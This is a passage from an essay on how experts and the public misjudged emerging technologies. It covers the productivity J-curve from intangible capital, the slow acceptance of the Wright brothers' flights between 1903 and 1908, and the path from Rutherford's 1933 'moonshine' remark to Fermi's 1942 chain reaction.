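In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that national statistics mislead during a technological transition. A firm that buys computers also has to train its staff, redesign their jobs and write new procedures. This work builds intangible capital, an asset that has no physical form but raises output in later years. National statistics count the computers as investment, and so as part of output, but mostly leave out the intangible capital, even though they count the hours people spend building it.

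Suppose a firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment a year to make 100 units of goods. For three years it moves a tenth of this labour and equipment to training and reorganisation, which builds 10 units of intangible capital a year. Each unit of this capital adds 0.2 units of goods in every later year. In year 4 all the labour and equipment goes back to making goods.

| Year | Goods made | Intangible capital built | Goods due to earlier intangible capital | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
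|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 2 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 94 | 10 | 4 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 6 | 106 | 100 |

In year 1 a statistician sees 90 units of goods from 100 units of input and records a 10% fall in productivity. Counting the 10 units of intangible capital the firm also produced would bring output back to 100. In year 4 the statistician sees 106 units of goods from 100 units of input and records a jump in productivity. But the firm is now also using 30 units of intangible capital, which provide services worth 6 units a year, so a full count would show 106 units of output from 106 units of input.

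Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs above its starting point, a little like the letter J. It understates true productivity while firms build more intangible capital than they get back from earlier investment, and overstates it once they get back more than they build. In this example true productivity never changes, because all the extra goods in year 4 are a return on the earlier investment. A technology that also made the firm more efficient would raise the figures in both columns.

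Intangible capital is hard to value because nobody records it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate it. If a dollar of investment in computers goes with much more than a dollar of extra market value, the difference may be intangible capital. After adjusting for the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark, was 15.9% above the official level. The estimate depends on investors having priced firms sensibly, though, and investors can share a mistaken enthusiasm.

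### Telling a lag from a failure

Now suppose that the firm in the example reorganises badly and learns nothing. It makes 90 units of goods a year for three years, then goes back to 100. Its first year looks exactly like the successful firm's, and if reorganisation pays off only once it is complete, so do its second and third. An economist who credits both firms with 30 units of intangible capital will be wrong about the one that learned nothing.

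Weak productivity during heavy investment could therefore mean either that a technology's benefits are late or that they will never come. Like other statistics that show little change, it should hardly alter anyone's view of which is true. David accepted that money spent during a transition can go into "blind alleys" that firms later abandon. He gave no date for the computer's benefits, so ten more years of weak figures would not have refuted him.

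While few firms have reorganised around a new technology, totals for the whole economy can't distinguish delayed benefits from failure. The best evidence comes from the firms that have already finished reorganising. If the benefits are only delayed, these firms should be doing better than similar firms that bought the same equipment but kept their old methods, and their lead should last. If the technology is a failure, they should do no better, however long ago they reorganised.

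For electric motors, this evidence existed by 1901, nearly two decades before the surge. Motors then supplied about a twentieth of factory power, but the manufacturers in Crocker's summary were already reporting gains of 20 to 30%. For computers, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published such evidence in 1996, when the official figures still looked dismal. They found high returns to spending on information systems at individual firms.

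This evidence can mislead too. Crocker's reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to install motors and were willing to discuss them at engineering meetings. Well-run firms may adopt a new technology first and would have pulled ahead anyway, so it is better to compare the same firm before and after it reorganises, alongside rivals that have not yet done so. A firm can also gain by taking customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to the total. Even a good result would not remove Gordon's doubts about the size of the effect, because a technology can bring large gains to the firms it suits and still suit only a small part of the economy.

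## The Wright brothers' flights, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. They made four flights that day, the longest covering 852 feet. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour. Yet most people did not believe in the machine until the brothers flew it in public in August and September 1908. Anyone near the field could see whether it flew, so the Wrights' claim was easier to check than the later claim that computers had raised productivity, which economists could argue about for years.

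### From Kitty Hawk to Le Mans

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried first. The US Army had paid $50,000 for his machine, which fell into the Potomac River right after launch on 7 October 1903. Two days later the New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial now famous for putting a working flying machine one to ten million years away. The writer was being sarcastic. He supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to learn to fly, or ten thousand if it had to grow the wings first, and allowed engineers a thousand times as long. His serious argument was that builders can never match a designer's calculations exactly, and that a flying machine leaves too little room for error. Langley failed again on 8 December. At least one writer at the time took his side. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* described the hostile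 newspaper comment as more regrettable than the failure itself.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected scientists in America, raised a different objection that October. He wrote that a flyer who stopped would fall "a dead mass", and he saw no way to land without wrecking the machine. By then the Wrights had made about a thousand glides and landed after each one, and Scientific American had described their gliding in 1902. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reports that Newcomb also thought it proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

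News of the Kitty Hawk flights reached the papers within two days, but the reports were badly garbled. On 2 January 1904, *A Flying-Machine That Flies* in Harper's Weekly reported the flights as fact but gave the distance as three miles, almost nineteen times the true figure.

In 1904 the brothers moved their experiments to a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. Wilbur flew the first full circle there on 20 September, and the brothers flew for a total of 49 minutes that year, according to the Library of Congress's timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*. Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies elsewhere in Ohio, saw the circle and described it in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, on 1 January 1905. In the article, "Wright Brothers", he asked readers to imagine a locomotive with white wings coming straight at them.

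On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes and came down only when his fuel ran out. Root also reported this flight in *The Wright Brothers Flying Machine to Date* (1905). The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years while they looked for a buyer.

The Wrights' own government was not interested in their machine. *U. S. Army Not Interested*, a chapter from Fred Kelly's biography of the brothers, reprints the letters. In January 1905 the Wrights told their congressman, Robert Nevin, that they had made 105 flights in 1904, and offered to supply machines at a contract price. The army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it could not pay for experiments, although the brothers had not asked it to, and that the machine was not yet at "the stage of practical operation". When the brothers offered again in October, the Board repeated its paragraph about financial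 assistance almost word for word. On 24 October, nineteen days after the flight of 24 miles, it declined to take any further action until someone produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator.

Bad luck may have played some part. Wilbur explained in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905) that Nevin had planned to take the first letter to William Howard Taft, the Secretary of War, and arrange a meeting, but fell ill and passed the letter on without seeing Taft. Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, replied in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) that he could not understand how the Board had mistaken an offer to sell for a request for money.

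*The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, published in Scientific American on 13 January 1906, treated the flights of 1905 as a French rumour. The editors changed their minds within three months, but the wider public still doubted the flights, even after reporters hid in the woods near Kitty Hawk in May 1908 and watched the brothers fly again. One of the reporters, Byron Newton, offered an account to a leading magazine, but the editor rejected it because it did not seem "to qualify either as fact or fiction".

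On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew two circles over a racecourse at Le Mans in France, in front of several French aviators. The flight lasted one minute and 45 seconds, far less than the brothers had managed three years before. Yet the newspaper Le Matin declared that a legend had disappeared and a mystery had been cleared up, according to *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017), a collection of French press reports summarized in English. In September Orville began flying for the US Army at Fort Myer, near Washington. Fewer than a thousand people came to the first flight. President Roosevelt's son remembered that they gasped in complete surprise when the machine left the ground.

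### Why people doubted

Many people had already claimed to have flown. In 1901 a newspaper published what looked like an eyewitness report of a powered flight in Connecticut by Gustave Whitehead, and more than a hundred other papers repeated it. Later investigators found poor records and witnesses who contradicted one another. Colonel Foster, the British military attaché in Washington, had this kind of testimony in mind in November 1905, when the Wrights offered to introduce him to people who had seen them fly. He answered that the War Office had already received many such descriptions and wanted him to see a flight for himself.

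With that record, it was sensible to think any new claim was probably false. The Wrights' claim was also much larger than anything before it. Scientific American pointed out that Langley had never successfully launched his full-sized machine and that his model had never flown more than a mile, while two unknown men were claiming to have flown 38 kilometres.

Other people believed the reports but misunderstood them. A Dayton newspaperman who heard that the Wrights had circled a field saw nothing new in it, because he put aeroplanes in the same category as airships. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had already flown an airship, a powered balloon, round the Eiffel Tower in 1901. One of the brothers' neighbours accepted that they had flown at Kitty Hawk but thought that special conditions on the coast had helped them and that they couldn't do it anywhere else.

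How much the brothers' own secrecy was to blame is disputed. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, argues that newspapermen invented the secrecy to excuse themselves. (The 1955 date comes from a reprint, but Kelly interviewed Orville, who died in 1948, for the article.) The pasture lay beside a public road and an electric railway. Before their first trial there in 1904, the brothers wrote to the Dayton and Cincinnati newspapers, inviting them to send reporters. A dozen or more came, but the engine ran badly, the wind was too light, and the machine flew about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, saw no better, and never came back.

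The evidence from the time mostly contradicts Kelly. Scientific American (1904) reported that the brothers had maintained "great secrecy" at a trial on 26 May. Root (1905) told his readers that he had spent the summer under a promise of secrecy, the first of his life. In October 1905 one witness talked, a crowd arrived with cameras, and the brothers ended their flights for the year. On 8 December Wilbur Wright told Chanute that they still hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret". Kelly was the brothers' authorised biographer and relied on what Orville remembered decades later. He is probably right that reporters were welcome in the spring of 1904, but they were no longer welcome by the autumn of 1905.

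The brothers had a good reason to hide the machine. They were mainly selling a way of controlling an aeroplane in the air, which a rival who saw it might copy, and they had no American patent until 1906. They were therefore willing to say that they flew, but not to give a demonstration that would reveal how. They wanted an agreement with the British before they would fly, but the British insisted on seeing a flight first.

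In March 1905 the Wright brothers offered the British government a machine at £500 for each mile of its longest trial flight. The government would not have to accept it unless a trial reached ten miles. A swindler would gain nothing from such terms, so the offer should have made officials take the brothers more seriously. A sincere inventor with a useless machine might have made the same offer, but then the government would have lost only a few days of an officer's time.

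The brothers' secrecy did more damage because few experts could vouch for them. Chanute was the best known of their friends, but Wilbur Wright (1906) acknowledged that Chanute had not seen the flights in question, and that the brothers had forbidden him to discuss the machine's construction, which he did know. The lack of expert witnesses is easy to overstate, though, since people can see whether a machine is in the air without being engineers.

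### Why the newspapers' silence proved so little

In January 1906, Scientific American also doubted the Wrights because they were offering their machine to France when their own government seemed the obvious buyer. The brothers had offered it to their own government first and had letters to prove it. But five weeks before the article, Wilbur had told Chanute that "complete suppression" of the letters was probably the best course.

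The editors also argued that American reporters, who would climb down a chimney for a story, would surely have found this one. But the Dayton papers were not pursuing it. Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of the Dayton Daily News, told Kelly that passengers from the electric railway used to come to his office to ask why the paper had printed nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," he said. Luther Beard, the managing editor of the Dayton Journal, often rode home in the same car as the brothers and was polite to them because he felt sorry for them. When he asked Orville whether they had really stayed up for five minutes, Orville said that they often did, and Beard concluded from his calm manner that it couldn't be important.

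The Dayton editors printed nothing because they thought flight was impossible. They would have printed nothing whether or not the brothers were flying, so their silence was almost no evidence either way. Readers elsewhere assumed that reporters had investigated and found nothing, which would have been good evidence against the Wrights, and each group's doubt seemed to confirm the other's.

The silence was not complete, because Root had published two accounts. According to Kelly, Root had also sent one to Scientific American and given the editor permission to use it.

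### The checks that settled it

In December 1905 Frank Lahm, an American member of the Aéro-Club de France, cabled relatives in Ohio to ask whether the Wrights' claims were true. His brother-in-law Henry Weaver, a businessman, spent a day in Dayton, where he had to ask at the telegraph office how to find the brothers. It was too late in the year to fly, so Orville took him to see witnesses, and Weaver left convinced. The head of a savings company said that nearly all his family had watched the flights, and his four-year-old son ran round the room imitating the propellers. Amos Stauffer, who farmed next to the pasture where the brothers flew, said he had watched the machine go round until he thought it would never stop.

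To check the Wright brothers' claims, Scientific American mailed a list of questions to the seventeen witnesses the brothers had named and received eleven replies. On 7 April, the magazine accepted the flights as genuine in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). In December, it published an editorial titled *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906).

Orville had chosen Weaver's witnesses, and the brothers had also supplied the seventeen names, so a determined sceptic could have suspected a plot, though it would have had to include a banker, several farmers and a beekeeper from another part of the state, none of whom stood to gain much. Robert Coquelle, a French sports journalist who visited Dayton that same month, said he had found witnesses himself, including the owners of the two nearest farms. His word is less reliable, because Kelly accuses him of inventing another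 part of his story. A Dayton editor could have got better evidence than any of these investigators by taking the electric railway to the pasture on a dry afternoon and watching for a flight.

Until the end of 1904, doubt was reasonable. The only famous flights had taken place on a remote beach, the published distance was wrong, and the reporters who went to the pasture had seen a machine fail. Root's article of January 1905 gave an exact date and a detailed description, which didn't prove the claim but did justify a trip to investigate. After the flight of 24 miles there were many witnesses, and by April 1906 readers of Scientific American had the result of a proper inquiry.

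Some informed people believed in the aeroplane well before 1908, although the usual story is that they took nearly five years. The French journal L'Aérophile accepted the flights in January 1906, little more than two years after Kitty Hawk. Others resisted good evidence. When members of the Aéro-Club heard Weaver's letter, they argued late into the night, and nearly all of them remained sceptical. Several Frenchmen were trying to build aeroplanes, and many members did not want to believe that Americans had succeeded first.

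People who believed the Wrights had flown were not always careful either. When the French flyer Henri Farman began making public flights, Scientific American reminded its readers that Americans had flown first, but it credited Whitehead as well as the Wrights.

### Proving flight and judging its importance

Root was right about what he had seen in 1904, and he knew that he could not say what it would lead to. He wrote that no one could yet answer the question "What use is it?", any more than Columbus could have known what would come of his voyage. He thought people might one day fly over the North Pole, which they did within a few decades, but he also thought, wrongly, that they might no longer need good roads, railway tracks and bridges.

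The Wrights themselves did not see much further. They offered the aeroplane to the army for scouting and carrying messages, and two Russian officers who watched Wilbur fly at Le Mans also thought of using it for reconnaissance. Orville told Kelly he thought that just after the first flights the brothers might have accepted $10,000 for all their worldwide rights. In 1908 the army agreed to pay $25,000 for a single machine. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was among the first scientists to accept that the Wrights had flown, but Kelly reports that in 1907 Bell thought the aeroplane would never be practical because its speed of 34 miles an hour was too dangerous.

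Louis Blériot, who was building his own aeroplanes, made the best forecast at Le Mans. He admitted that Wilbur's machine was better than the French ones, but said that others would soon overtake it and that aviation would make progress nobody could yet imagine. A year later he flew across the English Channel. Passenger travel took much longer to develop, and more people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s. Danto's ideal chronicler could have recorded on 17 December 1903 that a man had flown 852 feet, but not that he had started an industry.

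A government's refusal to buy the aeroplane is weak evidence that it didn't believe the machine could fly, because whether it flew and whether it was worth buying were separate questions. The British sent officers to Dayton and exchanged two dozen letters with the Wrights before declining in December 1906. By then the brothers felt sure that the US War Department no longer doubted them either, though it still made no offer. An official who fully believed in the 24-mile flight could reasonably have asked what an army would do with a machine that carried one man, lying on his stomach, in circles over a field.

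## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

Until 1939, most leading nuclear physicists thought it unlikely that people would ever get useful energy out of atoms. They were the people best placed to judge, but the answer depended on measurements that nobody had yet made and only a few laboratories could make. This made it much harder to check than the Wright brothers' claims, which anyone could have tested by going to a pasture near Dayton and watching.

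Scientists knew that the energy was there. By 1916 the chemist Frederick Soddy had pointed out that radioactive elements give off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had got from the same weight of other matter (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). But they release it over billions of years, and nobody had found a way to speed this up. H. G. Wells imagined one in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities.

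### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Reports of his exact words differ. In the Times report, reprinted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, in which he spoke only of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In a 1939 biography, he adds that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

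With the careful wording, Rutherford made a true statement about 1933. With the biographer's wording, he made a forecast that failed within ten years.

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. In 1932 his colleagues Cockcroft and Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. But by figures he gave later, only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

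Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, told the press that he agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence in California was less sure and called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said in 1936 that the goal seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced.

Neutrons offered a way round the problem. James Chadwick had identified them in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. Because they have no electric charge, the nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. In 1934 the Russian theorist Lev Landau said that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

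*Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford also saw this and was following "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

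But in January 1936 Rutherford told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He is unlikely to have pointed to the most promising route if he was trying to hide the prospect of atomic energy. It seems more likely that, as Badash and colleagues think, wild speculation in the newspapers irritated him.

### Szilard's idea

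Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He wrote in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

Leo Szilard's story of how he conceived the nuclear chain reaction comes from tapes he recorded in 1960, and the idea may have come less suddenly than he recalled. Badash and colleagues report that he also visited Rutherford and proposed a chain reaction using charged particles, which Rutherford knew would not work. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told a friend. They suggest that this rebuff may have turned his thoughts to neutrons.

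Szilard had conceived of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He favoured beryllium because an incorrect published value for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. In March 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In the application he also mentioned uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to consider.

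Leo Szilard wanted to pay someone to test all 92 known elements for one that could sustain a chain reaction, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. A group in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons for a different purpose.

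### Four years of unrecognised fission

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at one element after another in the spring of 1934. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest element known. When a nucleus absorbs a neutron, one of its neutrons may then turn into a proton. Segrè, a member of the group, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that they therefore hoped to make element 93 from uranium. Some uranium nuclei did turn into element 93, but others split into two much lighter nuclei, and the group mistook some of these fragments for the new element.

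Bad luck made the mistake easier to make. The group expected element 93 to behave like the metal rhenium. It doesn't, but technetium does. Technetium, which nobody had discovered until 1937, is a common fragment of split uranium. In another experiment, the group covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the particles it gives off naturally. The foil also blocked the fragments, which would have produced huge electrical pulses in their detector. Segrè had heard that physicists in Zurich saw such pulses and blamed them on a faulty detector.

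The chemist Ida Noddack, in Berlin, suggested the right answer almost immediately. In September 1934 she argued that Fermi should have compared his product with all the known elements, not only those close to uranium. She thought it conceivable that heavy nuclei "could break into several large fragments" (Nuclear Museum translation).

Researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew Noddack's article but did not follow it up. They had some excuse, because bombarding a heavy nucleus had only ever seemed to turn it into that of a nearby element in the periodic table, and she offered no experiment to show otherwise. But testing her idea would have taken little effort. Segrè thinks anyone who had really grasped it could easily have discovered fission in 1935, and he is equally astonished that Noddack never tried to test it. The uranium researchers already had the idea they needed in print, unlike Darwin,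 who missed the signs of glaciers in a Welsh valley because he lacked the idea of an ice age.

Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin at first confirmed the results from Rome. By late 1938 the Berlin list of products had grown to 16, supposedly belonging to elements 88 to 96. In Paris, Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch found a product that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57, but did not conclude that it was lanthanum. Hahn thought Curie had made a mistake in her chemistry and decided to repeat some of her experiments.

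This led Hahn and Strassmann to test some products that they took for radium. Radium is so similar to barium that chemists collect tiny amounts of it by adding barium and letting the two crystallise together. Repeated crystallising then concentrates the radium in some of the crystals. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, reported that this process concentrated real radium but not the product from uranium, even when both were in the same solution. The product was therefore barium, element 56, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's.

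Hahn and Strassmann were reluctant to believe their result. They wrote that, as chemists, they ought to call the substance barium, but that they could not yet take a step "which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics". The journal received their paper on 22 December 1938. The day before, Szilard had written to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent after a failed attempt with indium.

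Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, had fled to Sweden that summer, and Hahn wrote to her about the barium. Over Christmas, she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that a uranium nucleus might behave like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron could stretch it until the positive charges at its two ends pushed it apart. They calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts, while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts per atom. Frisch named the process fission, and on 13 January 1939 he detected the large pulses it produced.

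Other physicists accepted fission within days. When Frisch told Bohr about it, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh what idiots we all have been!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, but changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the pulses it produced on a screen. He was soon talking about power and bombs.

The old expectations still misled researchers. In a second paper, Hahn and Strassmann (1939) declared the presence of barium conclusively proven but kept their list of elements heavier than uranium. Segrè studied a product that was in fact element 93 and concluded that it wasn't, because it did not behave like rhenium.

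### What a chain reaction requires

Fission alone would not provide useful energy. If someone had to supply a neutron for every split, physicists would still be shooting at nuclei one at a time. They needed to know whether each fission would cause enough others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

k = neutrons released per fission × chance that each one causes another fission

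Each round of fissions is a generation. Starting with 1,000 fissions, the number in later generations depends on k as follows.

| k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 117,391 | 13.8 million |

The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Near 1, a small difference in k therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows, much as one person's threshold determined whether Kuran's ten-person society had one protester or nine.

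Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so k reaches 1 when 40% of them cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface, or atoms absorb them without splitting. In a larger lump, a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of material that brings k to exactly 1.

In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons. Frisch reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible because deposits of uranium still existed. Rutherford had used much the same argument years before, when he assured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". But the survival of uranium ore shows only that a chain reaction does not sustain itself in ore, where the uranium is impure and nobody has arranged it to reduce the loss of neutrons.

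### Fermi's ten per cent

By then Fermi had moved to Columbia University in New York, and Szilard was also living in the city. Around the end of January, Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that fission probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should keep the matter secret. Rabi reported back that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

They asked Fermi what he meant. He said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, and so of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him that chance of dying of pneumonia.

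The only source for this exchange is the tapes Szilard recorded two decades later, after his fears had come true, so the exact words and the figure are uncertain. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on AI from If Anyone Builds It, adds that Fermi reconsidered, but in Szilard's own account the two men disagreed from that day on.

The fact that chain reactions turned out to be possible does not show that Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was too low. If a careful person gives ten different events a ten per cent chance each, about one of them should happen. Szilard thought it very likely that fission released neutrons, but Rabi argued that even Fermi's own figure was high enough to worry about.

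Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, as a careful scientist does with an unproven claim. Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions. They knew the same physics and mainly disagreed about what to do before they had the evidence.

If secrecy were certain to prevent the harm from a German bomb, then at Fermi's odds it would be justified as long as its drawbacks were less than a tenth as great as that harm. If secrecy had only an even chance of working, its drawbacks would have to be less than a twentieth as great. The case for secrecy therefore depended on its chance of working as well as on the probability of a chain reaction.

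Physicists had good reason not to act on every frightening possibility. If they had stopped work for each warning, they would have given up a great deal of physics to avoid dangers that did not exist. In 1903 Rutherford joked that the right detonator might set off all the matter in the world. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston mentioned, and dismissed, the chance that a nuclear reaction might explode all the water on Earth. Five years later the bishop of Ripon suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years.

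Szilard's warning was different because he named a specific mechanism that he could test. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and used it with a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons. In one afternoon, on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn fired these at uranium and saw fast neutrons coming out. Despite his doubts, Fermi had set up his own experiment, and he also detected neutrons once he borrowed Szilard's source.

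Fermi and Szilard agreed on investigating but disagreed about whether to publish their results. Szilard had already written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February to propose that physicists in Britain, France and America keep any such results private. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. Then, on 18 March, Joliot's group published its own discovery that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought secrecy pointless, while Szilard thought Joliot would eventually have to join in. The head of the Columbia department decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed the news had already spread to Illinois. In fact, Szilard had told a colleague there in confidence.

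### From forty tonnes to 600 grams

Once physicists knew that fission released neutrons, the size of the critical mass became the main question. The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate in May 1939. According to Reed's *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, it was about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes if surrounded by a layer that reflected escaping neutrons. No aircraft of the time could have carried either amount. Reed treats this as an estimate for fast neutrons, while a contributor to *Physics Today* thinks Perrin had slowed neutrons in mind.

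Perrin's estimate was for natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. In February 1939 Bohr had suggested that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and experiments confirmed this a year later. Frisch was now in Britain, where the physicist Rudolf Peierls had worked out a formula for the critical size but had not put numbers into it. Around February 1940, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

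Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, calculated a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres, which alarmed them. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams. They suggested about a kilogram for a bomb, which would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city.

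The estimate of 600 grams was far too low. Physicists now put the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 at roughly 50 kilograms. The main error was in the fission cross-section, which measures how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus it passes. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points out that Frisch and Peierls assumed a value twenty times the one then known.

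The critical mass depends strongly on the fission cross-section. Halving the cross-section doubles the distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, which doubles the critical radius and multiplies the mass by eight. Frisch and Peierls used too large a cross-section, which made their estimate of the mass too low. They also assumed that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei. This raised the estimate, because bouncing keeps neutrons inside the sphere for longer, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

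Historians of physics disagree about how serious the mistakes were. The 2026 paper calls both assumptions physically wrong. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, accepts that the result was a gross underestimate but argues that the assumed cross-section was reasonable for its time. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis fundamentally sound. The memorandum was a far better guide to action than its estimate of the critical mass, because an aircraft can carry even 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls succeeded mainly by asking about pure uranium-235 rather than by improving on Perrin's arithmetic.

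Later copies contain additional mistakes. The Atomic Archive's copy gives the neutrons' speed as a billionth of a centimetre per second instead of a billion centimetres. *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Reed, 2022) discusses how transcription errors have spread from one printing to the next.

### What outsiders could know

Before January 1939, people outside nuclear physics had almost no chance of judging correctly whether atomic energy would be useful. They could read Wells, or reports that Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr doubted it. Szilard's patent was secret, and even the experts did not know that they had been splitting uranium for years.

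On 28 January 1939, the Evening Star in Washington put fission on its front page, but reported that the discovery had "at present no significance" as a source of power. The New York Times suggested that Rutherford might have been wrong after all. Badash and colleagues conclude that it was common knowledge that year that a bomb of enormous power had come closer, but most nuclear physicists thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

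A newspaper reader could know that a bomb was possible but had no good way to tell whether it was likely. That depended on the number of neutrons released per fission, the cross-sections and the difficulty of separating uranium-235, and by 1940 the most important calculation was secret. Officials could not easily judge the experts either. In August 1940, according to The New York Review of Books, US military intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, calling Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and saying that Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Hitler, was reported to be very pro-German.

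### Chicago, 2 December 1942

Fermi spent these years trying to get a chain reaction in natural uranium, without separating the uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so he needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many. He and Szilard first tried water. When the physicist George Placzek told them water would absorb too many neutrons, Szilard gave it up, but Fermi kept looking for an arrangement that would make it work. In July 1939 Szilard's calculations suggested that graphite was promising.

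Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of graphite and uranium, first at Columbia and then at the University of Chicago, using materials purer than anyone had made before. On 2 December 1942 in Chicago, they started a chain reaction, controlled it and shut it off. This made them confident that no law of nature was likely to rule out a bomb.

After the crowd left, Szilard shook Fermi's hand. In a recollection published by the AIP, Szilard said he told Fermi that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

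## Transformations announced too early or wrongly

Many later experts overestimated atomic energy, which most experts before 1939 had underestimated. Less than twelve years after Fermi's team started a chain reaction in Chicago, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast electricity too cheap to meter.

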